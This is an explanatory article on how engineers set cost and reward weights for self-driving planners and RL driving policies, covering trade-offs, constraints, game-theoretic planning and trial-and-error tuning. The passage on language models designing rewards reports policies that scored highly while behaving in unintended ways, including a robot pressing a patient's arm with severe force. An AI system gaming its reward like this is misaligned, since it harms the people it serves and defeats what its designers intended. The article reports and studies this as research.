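# Setting cost weights by hand in driving planners that interact with other road users

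## What do the weights in a driving planner do?

Several times a second, the software of a self-driving car has to choose where the car will be over the next few seconds. It decides, for example, whether to brake for a van edging out of a side road, how much room to leave a cyclist and which gap in traffic to take. The part that makes these choices is the planner, and the car it controls is the ego vehicle. Many planners score possible trajectories, where a trajectory is a path together with a speed at each point along it. The planner measures how much delay a trajectory would cause, how hard the car would brake and how near it would come to other people, then combines these measurements into a single number using a formula called the cost function. The car follows the trajectory with the lowest number that the planner can find.

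Seconds, metres and probabilities of collision can't be added directly, so the designer first multiplies each by a number called its weight. Engineers usually find the weights by trial and error. These few numbers can determine who yields at a junction, how closely two cars pass and sometimes whether they collide.

### The weighted sum

In symbols, the cost of a trajectory is

J = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + w3·f3 + …

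Each f is a cost term, one measured quantity such as delay, and each w is the weight of that term. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give an example with only two terms, for a car that has to steer along a given path:

J = C1·Σ e(i)² + C2·Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the distance between the car and the path at moment i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j. The first sum grows as the car strays from the path, and the second grows as the steering wheel moves about. Increasing C2 makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift farther from the path.

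A car among other road users needs more terms than that. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use deviation from a reference path, deviation from a desired speed, steering angle, control effort and the probability of a collision. Other planners differ in detail, but the usual list looks much like this:

| Cost term | What it typically measures | Effect of a higher weight |
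|---|---|---|
| Progress | Travel time, or the gap between actual and desired speed | The car holds its target speed more strictly |
| Comfort | Acceleration, and jerk (how fast acceleration changes) | A smoother ride and slower reactions |
| Lane keeping | Sideways distance from the lane centre | Less swerving, including around obstacles |
| Closeness | Distance to other road users | Wider berths and longer waits |
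| Collision | Predicted overlap, or the probability of one | More cautious driving |

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error in a simulator, write the cost function as a reward function, in which higher is better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a reward is a cost multiplied by −1. A penalty of 5 in a cost function is therefore a reward of −5, and whatever is true of the weights in one function is true in the other. Reinforcement-learning papers often call the weights coefficients.

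Adding the weighted terms into one score is a design decision. A planner could instead compute the whole set of Pareto solutions, the plans that cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another, and leave the choice among them for later. *Optimization-Based Trajectory Planning for Tractor-Trailer Vehicles on Curvy Roads* (2025) considers this but uses a weighted sum because it is simpler. The weighted sum is also the norm in reinforcement learning for driving, according to Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*. But Knox and colleagues point out that a sum may be the wrong form if success means both arriving and not crashing, because a good score on one term can make up for a bad score on the other.

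### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose the ego vehicle comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. Waiting until the road widens costs 8 seconds and brings the car no closer to the rider. Overtaking now costs no time but 2 units of closeness, where one unit might stand for a second spent within a metre and a half of somebody. The two plans cost

J(wait) = 8 · w_delay

J(overtake) = 2 · w_closeness

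and the car overtakes until the closeness weight exceeds four times the delay weight. With a delay weight of 1 and a closeness weight of 3, waiting costs 8 and overtaking costs 6, so the car pulls out. Raise the closeness weight to 5 and overtaking costs 10, so the car stays behind. With weights of 10 and 50 the costs become 80 and 100, and the car still stays behind.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which plan the planner chooses, because every plan's cost is multiplied by that number and the plans stay in the same order. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so a cost function with five weights has four free numbers.

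The ratio between two weights sets how much of one quantity the car will accept to avoid a unit of another. With a closeness weight of 5 and a delay weight of 1, the car will accept up to five seconds of delay to avoid one unit of closeness. If the software counted delay in minutes, the same behaviour would need a delay weight sixty times as large, so a large weight in a published table is not evidence that its designer cared a great deal about that term. There is also no established rate for trading seconds of delay against nearness to a cyclist. Knox and colleagues suspect that the lack of a principled way to weigh unlike quantities is part of why designers resort to trial and error.

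### Penalties and hard constraints

In the cyclist example, closeness adds a penalty that other penalties can outweigh. At a ratio of 5, the car waits 8 seconds but would not wait 11, because the penalty for 11 seconds of delay exceeds the penalty of 10 for overtaking. This trade-off may be acceptable for a close pass but not for a collision, so designers often rule out collisions with a hard constraint, which is a condition that a plan must meet regardless of the other terms.

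Gerdes and Thornton give two reasons against using a very large weight in place of a constraint. First, when some costs are orders of magnitude larger than others, the optimisation can become numerically ill-behaved and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. Second, a sum of costs obscures the fact that avoiding a pedestrian takes priority over smooth steering, however abrupt the steering has to be. A constraint makes that priority explicit, and a rule against crossing a double yellow line can also be written as a constraint.

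In practice, planners combine hard constraints with weighted penalties. The planner in *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (2026) puts an infinite penalty on any trajectory whose predicted footprint overlaps another vehicle's, which works as a hard constraint. It puts finite penalties on closeness and jerk. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' planner penalizes a trajectory in proportion to its collision probability, with an adjustable weight, and adds a very large but finite fixed penalty once that probability passes 5 per cent.

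A planner with hard constraints can still need weights, because sometimes no available plan satisfies every constraint, as when the only way round a crash is across the double yellow line. Gerdes and Thornton describe a common remedy called a soft constraint. The solver enforces the rule if some plan can satisfy it, and otherwise replaces it with a very high cost. The weights on those costs then determine which rule the planner breaks.

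### Planners for one car

Where weights enter a driving system depends on how the system makes decisions. The simplest case is a planner that optimises for the ego vehicle alone. It takes a forecast of where other road users will go, searches for a low-cost trajectory given that forecast, carries out the first fraction of a second, and then replans. The planner uses the weights in every cycle, so an engineer who changes one sees the effect in the next cycle.

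Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use a version based on random sampling. Their planner generates many random sequences of steering and acceleration commands, simulates each one and computes its cost. It then follows a blend of the sequences, in which a sequence whose cost is S above the lowest gets a share proportional to exp(−S/β), where β is a fixed setting called the temperature.

Because of this blending, the overall size of the weights matters as well as their ratios. If the costs of two sequences differ by 1 and β is 1, the lower-cost sequence gets about 73 per cent of the blend. Multiplying every weight by ten raises the difference to 10 and gives that sequence more than 99.99 per cent. This changes the command sent to the wheels, even though the ranking stays the same. The Delft group therefore divides its adjustable weights by their average and multiplies them by a fixed constant,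 which preserves their ratios and keeps their overall size in a range where the sampler works well.

### Planners that solve a game

Other drivers react to what the ego vehicle does, so a forecast that ignores the ego vehicle leaves out those reactions. Game-theoretic planners model them by giving every car its own cost function, with its own weighted terms, and searching for plans that are consistent with each other.

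A car's best response is the plan with the lowest cost for that car, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each car, in which every plan is a best response to the rest, so no car can lower its cost by changing only its own plan.

Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, illustrate the idea with a merge, scored in rewards. Car A can yield or accelerate, and car B can merge early or late. If B merges early, A earns 2 points for yielding and 1 for accelerating. If B merges late, A earns 5 for yielding and 3 for accelerating, so yielding is A's best response either way. Lin and Tian add that such clear cases are rare in real traffic. Usually A's best plan depends on B's, and B's on A's, which is why planners need a notion of equilibrium.

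The most direct way to find an equilibrium is to check, for every combination of plans, whether any road user could do better by changing its own plan. *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (2025) describes this method. The search may find no equilibrium, and some situations have several.

Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, built a small working example for two vehicles whose paths cross, tested in simulation and on one-tenth-scale cars. Each vehicle's cost has three weighted terms:

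- a speed term, which adds 1 for every time step at a standstill and nothing at the desired speed;
- an effort term, the square of the acceleration;
- a collision term, which rises smoothly from about 0 when the vehicles are far apart towards 2 per time step when they are well inside a set safety distance.

The planner tries every pair of accelerations, predicts the next 1.5 seconds for each pair, and picks the pair that minimises a joint function of both cars' costs, designed so that its minimum is a Nash equilibrium. The collision penalty is capped, so if the speed weight were more than twice the collision weight, 1.5 seconds at a standstill would have a higher cost, ignoring effort, than 1.5 seconds deep inside the other car's safety distance.

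When both simulated cars started from identical positions and speeds, both yielded at equilibrium, which avoided a crash but gave neither car the right of way. Kataria and colleagues also tried a leader-follower version, in which one car chooses first and anticipates the other's best response. The leader went first in the symmetric case, but it still yielded when the collision penalty dominated its cost.

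Hard constraints also apply in games, but whether a plan is feasible then depends on the other cars' plans, since two cars cannot occupy the same spot. *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term generalized Nash equilibrium for a set of plans in which no driver can lower their own cost by switching alone to another feasible plan. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, tested a planner of this type on a Renault Zoé that met a human driver at a four-way junction on a test track. The planner estimates how much each driver could lower their cost by switching plans alone, adds the two reductions, and searches for a pair of plans where the total is close to zero. Each driver's cost, including the human's, is a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort and travel time.

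### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

A policy is a learned rule that maps what the vehicle observes to an action. During training, the simulator scores each step with the reward function, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time. Once training ends, the policy drives without using the reward function. The weights affect the policy only through training, so a designer who wants a different trade-off has to change them and train again. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports training times of 8 to 10 days per model on one high-end graphics processor.

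Reward conditioning gets around this. The designer draws the weights at random for each simulated driver and feeds them to the policy as an extra input, so one policy learns many driving styles and someone can select one afterwards. In work by Sisask and colleagues, some simulated drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignore collisions and keep to the middle of their lane. The reward for reaching a waypoint is always 0.25. For testing, the team set the variable coefficients to the highest values used in training, which penalised collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres as heavily as training allowed relative to that fixed reward.

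Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, do much the same and publish the "careful-driver" setting they finally select. It weights comfort at 0.05 and progress at 0.0025. One time step with a longitudinal acceleration above 3 m/s² subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and a second of driving along the lane at more than 2.5 m/s adds 0.0025, so one time step of hard braking cancels twenty seconds of progress reward.

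## Why are the weights found by trial and not calculated?

To calculate the weights, a designer would need to know the right exchange rate between every pair of cost terms. Knox and colleagues describe four obstacles to finding these rates. Even weights that matched the designer's priorities perfectly might produce bad driving, because the weights must also keep the numbers in a range that the solver or learning algorithm can work with.

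### Many quantities, no common unit

Knox and colleagues list eight things that a full cost function for driving would have to cover: progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside, from cyclists to the climate. The designer has to measure each one before weighing them against each other, and the measuring alone is hard.

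Progress is hard to measure. If the measure is the share of the route covered, which is an obvious choice, a service that always drops its passenger exactly halfway has the same 50 per cent average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. No weight on this term can separate the two, although Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. Legal penalties are just as hard to measure, because they come as fines, hours spent dealing with police and courts, and sometimes time in prison, with no obvious way to convert between them. A passenger may also feel a moment of fear when the driver brakes late, which a count of collisions would not record.

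The difficulty grows with the number of terms. In *Runtime-Bounded Tunable Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Dolan and Lee (2016) mention an earlier planner whose cost function had thirteen terms. They argue that with so many terms, engineers lose any physical intuition for what each weight does and struggle to justify one set of weights over another.

### People who want different things

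People other than the passengers also have an interest in how a car drives. Knox and colleagues' list of stakeholders includes ride-hailing companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and local residents. In the earlier example of the car behind a cyclist, the delay affects the passenger and the closeness affects the cyclist, so the ratio between those two weights divides a burden between two people. A designer could not decide how to divide it by measuring more accurately.

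The right weighting may also vary, because driving culture differs between regions and the same car may serve different people on different days. Knox and colleagues conclude that a designer might ideally need many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input.

### No accepted test of a cost function

A calculation also needs a target. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a reward function matches its stakeholders' interests, and found none. They also found no written account of common practice, but from what they had heard, designers train a policy, judge its driving by eye and then consider which part of the reward function might have caused any behaviour they dislike. Knox and colleagues' checks can expose a bad reward function, but passing them does not prove that a function is good.

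*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares a person's preferences between sets of trajectories with the preferences that the reward function implies. The paper warns that the result could mislead a designer if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. The metric also uses only one stakeholder's preferences at a time, so it does not resolve disagreements between a passenger and a cyclist.

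### Rewards for hints about good driving

The fourth obstacle is delay. Much of the value of a drive comes at the end, when the passenger reaches the destination. If a learning algorithm receives one reward after twenty minutes, it is hard to determine which of its many actions led to that reward. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane. Researchers call this reward shaping.

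Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found reward shaping in 13. Those papers, for instance, rewarded overtaking or penalised changing lanes and steering away from straight. Such hints can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In one racing study, the researchers noted that their cars fell short of the best line partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

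Weights are harder to calculate for shaping terms, which are added to guide the learner, because the behaviour they reward or penalise has no value of its own to measure. For example, driving 20 centimetres to the left of the lane centre on an empty road harms nobody. The useful weight for a penalty on that offset depends on how well it helps the learner, and the only way to find out is to train a policy and see how it drives.

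Safe forms of shaping guarantee that the best policies stay the same with or without the hints, but they require the designer to write the true reward and the shaping reward separately. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight separated the two.

Leaving the hints out also causes problems. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several published reward designs and reports that a design with only penalties produced policies with a speed near zero, since a stationary car avoids most penalties. A richer hand-tuned mixture got the car moving, but it often swung from side to side around the lane centre. Another design gave collisions ten times the weight of abrupt movements and produced driving that was comfortable but often too cautious.

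### Weights also do numerical work

Part of a weight's size comes only from the units, as with seconds and minutes of delay. *Parameter Tuning Under Uncertain Road Perception in Driver Assistance Systems* (Greiser, Rathgeber and colleagues, 2025) describes a BMW steering planner that penalises, among other things, squared errors in lane position and in curvature. Lane position is measured in metres, while curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend, so a bend with a 500-metre radius has a curvature of only 0.002. To make the terms comparable in size, the researchers divided each by the typical variance of its error, then varied the resulting weights at random by a factor of up to four. The weights on lane position ranged from about 6 to 77, and those on curvature from about 230,000 to 2.9 million.

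Reward functions in reinforcement learning have similar gaps between weights. One in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) has coefficients ranging from 0.000025 for each time step to 3.0 for a collision, a ratio of 120,000. Some of the gap is because the time penalty applies at every step and collisions are rare.

Greiser and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates a designer's priorities from the planner weights that best serve them. They used ten sets of weights, each representing what a designer might want. For each set, an algorithm searched for the planner weights whose driving scored best under that set. The planner steered by a camera's imperfect estimate of the lane, while the score used the lane's true centre. If weights only expressed priorities, one would expect the planner to score best with the designer's own set.

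The weights found by search beat the designer's original weights in seven cases out of ten on recorded road data that the search had not used. The cost fell by 4.13 per cent on average, with results ranging from a 15 per cent reduction to a 1.4 per cent increase. In the most successful case, the search cut the planner's curvature weight from about 2 million to about 8, even though the designer's score still counted curvature in full. The new weights compensated for errors in the camera's estimate. The average gain is small, and the simulations covered lane keeping with no other vehicles, but they show that a planner can serve a priority better by giving it almost no weight.

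Gu and colleagues note that weighted sums often have local minima, which are plans that score better than any similar plan but are not the best overall. An optimiser can get stuck in one, and then its answer depends on where it started as well as on the weights.

The results of training also depend on more than which driving the designer prefers. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, took reward functions that had trained poor drivers, adjusted their weights until their scores correlated almost perfectly with those of a good reward function, and then trained new drivers. A gap in performance could remain even though the two functions now agreed almost completely about which driving was better.

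### Pricing everything in euros

If every cost term were expressed in the same currency, the designer could add them up without weights. Knox and colleagues suggest this as a possible solution, and were surprised by how many outcomes of driving already have a price. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which a designer could use to convert a small change in the risk of death into dollars. At the time, they knew of nobody who had used a financial objective to optimise a self-driving car.

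Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based nearly all the weights on real prices for a simulated lorry driving 2.2 kilometres of motorway among 15 cars. Electricity cost €0.50 per kilowatt-hour and the driver €50 per hour. A collision, a near-collision or leaving the road cost €1,000, the owner's typical share of an insurance claim. The lorry earned €2.78 for arriving, the €2.315 cost of an ideal trip plus 20 per cent profit. Only a small penalty for changing lanes was not based on a real price.

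The team multiplied the payment for arrival by a weight and trained the truck with different values of it:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 3.6% | 1% | 98.8% |
| Ran out of time | 93.4% | 96.8% | 0.4% |
| Crashed or left the road | 3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Average speed | 2.39 m/s | 1.56 m/s | 18.24 m/s |
| Energy and driver cost per trip | €6.88 | €6.91 | €3.58 |

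At the true price, the truck drove at walking or jogging pace until its time ran out. A weight of 10 did slightly worse, so the first two results gave no reason to expect that a larger weight would work. At a weight of 36, which makes arrival worth about €100, nearly every trip succeeded.

Pathare and colleagues explain that an ideal trip earns a profit of only 46 cents, too weak a signal for the agent to learn from. Their figures support this. Judged by true prices, the truck trained on those prices (weight 1) did worse than the truck trained on an inflated price for arrival (weight 36). An average trip loses about €37 at weight 1 and about €9 at weight 36, if each crash or departure from the road costs €1,000, arrival earns €2.78, and near-collisions and lane changes are left out.

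The weight of 36 not only helped the learner but also made driving score better than staying parked. At the true prices and a crash rate of 0.8 per cent, staying parked was the better choice, because a truck that never moved would have lost only about €7, all of it in driver's wages. The prices are also open to question. The €1,000 covers what a crash costs the truck's owner but leaves out any injury to other people, so setting the prices also involves choosing whose losses to count.

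The team also tried to do without the weight. With only actual costs and revenue in the reward, the truck reached its target in 2.5 per cent of trips. Part of the trouble was that driving slowly increased the wage cost, while driving fast increased the electricity cost. Dividing both costs by the distance covered in each time step raised the success rate to 73 per cent, but the reward function then added euros per metre to euros, so its terms no longer shared a unit.

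Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) say in a follow-up, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, that the earlier approach required careful manual tuning, which engineers can find tedious and difficult. They still measure safety, energy and time in money. The new policy takes the weights on these three objectives as an input, much as in reward conditioning, but someone still has to choose them.

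### The tuning loop

Since they can't calculate the weights, designers experiment. Knox and colleagues call the procedure trial-and-error reward design. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The designer chooses the cost terms and gives each a starting weight.
2. The planner drives through some test scenarios. A learned policy has to train first, which took about four hours per million time steps in the 2024 truck study.
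3. The designer watches the driving, and often also computes measures that are separate from the reward, such as the share of trips completed.
4. The designer decides which term is probably to blame for any bad behaviour and changes its weight, or adds or removes a term.
5. The designer goes back to the second step, and stops when the driving is satisfactory.

*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) gives an example from a racing game in which a language model took the designer's place. The first reward function had a weight of 1 on speed and −1 on leaving the road. The car completed none of its test drives and ran out of time in 94 per cent of them. The language model then added a reward for staying on the track, also with a weight of 1. This made the car faster, and it completed 13.6 per cent of its drives, but it left the road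 in 83 per cent, up from 6 per cent. The success rate also varied widely between five training runs with the same weights, so a designer who had watched only one run could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Setting weights by trial and error is very common. Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind ten of the driving papers, and eight groups described how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight had started with a weighted sum and then changed the weights or the terms by hand until the policy drove acceptably. This is a small sample of research projects, but Greiser and colleagues say that experts often tune optimisation-based planners by hand too, and that the right weights depend on both the vehicle and the scenario. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners in various fields, and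 92 per cent had used trial and error for their latest reward function.

### How tuning goes wrong

In this loop, the designer tests weights only in the situations they thought to include. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, warn that a reward function that works in those situations may produce unwanted behaviour in new ones. Choosing the hardest scenes for testing can also miss failures. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a reward function led the automated car to crash on a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars, even though a standard measure of difficulty rated such scenes as easy.

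Knox and colleagues suspect that designers tune with short training runs and then train the final policy for longer. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found capability thresholds at which learners suddenly changed their behaviour and did much worse on the true objective. A flaw in the weights could therefore go unnoticed throughout tuning and appear only in the final policy.

Booth and colleagues studied the effects of trial and error on a small task unrelated to driving, whose true goal is simple to state. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not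 thirsty.

The researchers first tested whether a reward function that suits one learner also suits another. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a simple algorithm. They then changed either the learning rate or the discount factor, which determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Each time, they ranked the reward functions by the true scores of the agents trained on them.

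The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. One reward function earned a total of at most about 20,000 points with a discount factor of 0.99 and at least 86,000 with a factor of 0.8. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 reward functions and four algorithms, the correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C.

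Booth and colleagues then gave the same task to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and could test as many combinations as time allowed. They tried about four reward functions each, and 53 per cent submitted one that failed to describe the task, meaning that a perfect learner would have followed the wrong strategy in at least some layouts of the grid. Nearly all participants (97 per cent) added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

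The researchers also looked for overfitting, where a designer tunes the reward function to one learning algorithm at the expense of others. Of the 22 participants to whom the test applied, 15 had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is rather harsh, because the researchers had asked for the best combination of reward function and algorithm, then judged the reward function with algorithms the participant might not have chosen. The 53 per cent figure is more worrying because it concerns mistakes about the task itself.

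Most of those mistakes happened because participants rated how good each situation was and forgot that the agent adds up its rewards over time. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that not being thirsty is good. The agent's best strategy was then to stand by the water and drink forever. Driving rewards can contain the same mistake. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision among the reward terms in use, and a parked car can collect that bonus indefinitely.

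It is hard to say how well the figures apply to driving. Professional engineers have far more than an hour, but their cost functions have more than four numbers. They also have no agreed true score like the one Booth and colleagues used to tell that a reward function was wrong.

### Language models in the designer's place

Language models can now do much of the designer's work in the loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes how such systems work. The model receives a description of the task, usually along with the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy on each, scores the policies, and sends the best reward function back to the model with statistics on how each term behaved. The model then revises it.

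The researchers report that the resulting rewards are usually much better than those people write, but the method is still trial and error. In one run on a button-pressing task for a robot, the same model wrote eight candidate reward functions. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced a policy that never succeeded. Further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because most of the reward functions were weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjusted the coefficients.

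This work has also produced little general advice. The team tested 30 design choices for the loop, such as how to summarise feedback for the model, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, and many of the team's own ideas did not.

High scores did not guarantee the intended behaviour either. Of 67 policies for humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward. Two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and found all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters and no driving tasks. Even so, a system that can try more weights in a day needs a score that reflects what people want, and no such score is generally accepted for driving.

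### What designers learn by watching

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. The first is tuning a separate shaping reward, which gives the learner hints but doesn't define the task. The second is when a trained policy's behaviour changes the designer's understanding of good driving. For example, an engineer might watch a car follow a cyclist at a distance that seemed adequate on paper, and see the cyclist keep glancing back. The engineer has then learned that following distance matters to cyclists in a way the cost function missed, and is right to change the function.

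Watching the planner drive also catches gross errors. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards they examined, and suggest that the designers had probably found and removed any during tuning. Hand-set weights can at least be inspected, and Greiser and colleagues note that in practice engineers often prefer tuning to more advanced algorithms, partly because it is more transparent.

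A designer who raises a weight may not know whether the change corrects the goal or only helps the learner reach it. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward function, one to define the task and judge the results, and another that the designer can tune freely to aid training. In the truck study, the €2.78 for arriving would belong in the first version and the weight of 36 in the second.

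## How much does one car's behaviour change when a weight changes?

In the truck study, raising the weight on arrival from 1 to 10 did nothing useful, while a weight of 36 got the truck to its target on nearly every trip. Policies trained in traffic with copies of themselves can also have such thresholds. Planners that use their weights directly can respond just as unevenly, for reasons that simple arithmetic explains. The arithmetic is easiest to follow if we assume that other road users move the same way whatever the ego vehicle does, so that every change in the ego vehicle's driving comes from its own weights.

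### Gradual changes and jumps

Suppose a parked van blocks part of the lane, and the ego vehicle would just touch it by keeping to its line. Moving d metres to the side leaves a gap of d metres. The designer would like a gap of 2 metres but also wants the car to stay near its line, so the cost of passing is

J(pass) = d² + w·(2 − d)²

where w is the weight on closeness. The gap with the lowest cost is 2w/(1 + w) metres. That comes to 1 metre at a weight of 1, about 1.05 metres at 1.1 and 1.33 metres at 2, so a small change in the weight makes a small change in the gap.

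The car can also stop and wait for the van to leave. If the delay costs 3, waiting costs 3 at any closeness weight, while passing at the best gap costs 4w/(1 + w). The two costs are equal at a weight of 3. The car passes with a gap of almost 1.5 metres just below that weight and stops behind the van just above it. An engineer raising the weight in steps from 1 to 2.9 would see the gap widen by half a metre, with no sign that the next step would stop the car.

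A switch point is a weight at which two plans have the same cost. The two plans are usually different manoeuvres, because a compromise between them is seldom sensible. For example, a car that went halfway round the van and stopped would block the oncoming lane.

Tests with a drone in *Local Path Planning and Obstacle Avoidance for an Omnicopter Platform* (2026) gave similar results. A higher clearance weight kept the drone farther from an obstacle beside its path, but when the weight was too high, the planner stalled or ran out of time. An obstacle directly on the path was harder to handle because the planner had to commit to one side and the symmetric layout did little to favour either.

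### A compromise that no weights select

Jumps can also skip over a plan the designer would have liked. Suppose a planner scores three plans for risk and delay. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can set the delay weight to 1 and call the risk weight r.

| Plan | Risk | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cautious) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B (compromise) | 6 | 6 | 6r + 6 |
| C (bold) | 10 | 0 | 10r |

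B costs less than A only if r is below 2/3, and less than C only if r is above 3/2. No number meets both conditions, so the planner never picks B with any positive weights. It picks C when r is below 1 and A when r is above 1. As the risk weight passes the delay weight, risk drops from 10 to 0 and delay rises from 0 to 10 in one step. A designer who finds C too dangerous and A too slow cannot get B by adjusting the ratio, even though neither A nor C beats B on both risk and delay.

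If B scored 4 on risk and 4 on delay, it would win at every ratio between 2/3 and 3/2. A graph of risk against delay shows the difference. The straight line from A to C passes through the points where risk and delay add up to 10. The plan at (4, 4) lies on the side of that line nearer zero, and the plan at (6, 6) lies beyond it, in a dent in the trade-off curve. Points with the same weighted cost also lie on a straight line, and the planner in effect slides such a line outwards from zero until it touches a plan. Changing the weights tilts the line, but at any tilt it touches A or C before it reaches a plan in the dent.

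Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) explain in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* why motion planning produces such dents. When a robot can take two routes round an obstacle, and one route can't be gradually shifted into the other without hitting it, the measure of closeness is not convex (bowl-shaped), so the trade-off curve can have dents. Trying more finely spaced weights still misses the plans that lie in them.

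One test used a simulated car on a three-lane road with a human-driven car nearby. The cost function had four terms: heading, lane position, speed and distance to the other car. Two hundred random sets of weights gave only 22 distinct trade-offs, and the trajectories were variations on a few basic types. So a large change in the weights often had little effect on the car's behaviour, and some trade-offs could not be reached at all.

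Whether it matters that a weighted sum never selects B depends on what the numbers mean. If risk and delay simply add up over many trips, a car that chose A half the time and C the other half would average 5 units of each, which is better than B on both counts, so leaving out B is correct. But a passenger may accept 6 units of delay and refuse 10, and a cyclist exposed to 10 units of risk gains nothing from someone else's safer pass. For these people the harm grows faster than the number, so the cost function should too. Squaring both terms is enough here. At equal weights, A and C then have a cost of 100 each and B has a cost of 72, and B has the lowest cost whenever the ratio of the weights is between 9/16 and 16/9. How the designer measures a term can therefore matter as much as its weight.

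Wilde and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted maximum, which scores a plan by its largest weighted term. At equal weights, A and C score 10 and B scores 6, so B wins. In principle, a designer can now select any plan on the trade-off curve with some set of weights, and in the car experiment the number of distinct trade-offs rose from 22 to 29. The main drawback is computing time. For planners that search a network of possible routes, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) proposes a faster method. The designer still has to choose the weights, because each choice yields only one plan, as *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) points out.

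### Many changes make no difference

Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019), in *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner*, measured how often changing a weight matters in a planner from an industrial partner. The planner lists possible short paths, scores each and follows the one with the lowest score. The team altered six of its weights, covering sideways acceleration, speeding, hard acceleration, hard braking and sharp turns. They multiplied one weight at a time by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10, and ran each altered planner through ten scenarios.

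In 29 of the 60 pairings of a weight with a scenario, none of the seven changes altered the car's path. At least one change altered the closest distance to another object in 19 pairings, and the maximum acceleration in only five. These counts include differences of any size. A 10 per cent increase altered the path only for the hard-braking weight, and a 10 per cent cut only for the hard-acceleration weight.

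A planner responds only to differences between plans. If every available path keeps to the speed limit, the speeding penalty is zero for all of them, and changing its weight has no effect. In Laurent and colleagues' tests, that weight mattered in one scenario, where two objects crossed closely in front of the car, and only when the team removed the penalty completely. A weight on conflicts at junctions would likewise have no effect on an empty motorway.

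In one scenario, the car's behaviour did change abruptly. Driving on the left, the car had to turn right across the path of an oncoming vehicle. Some altered weights made the car accelerate harder and cross first, while others made it hold back and let the other vehicle pass.

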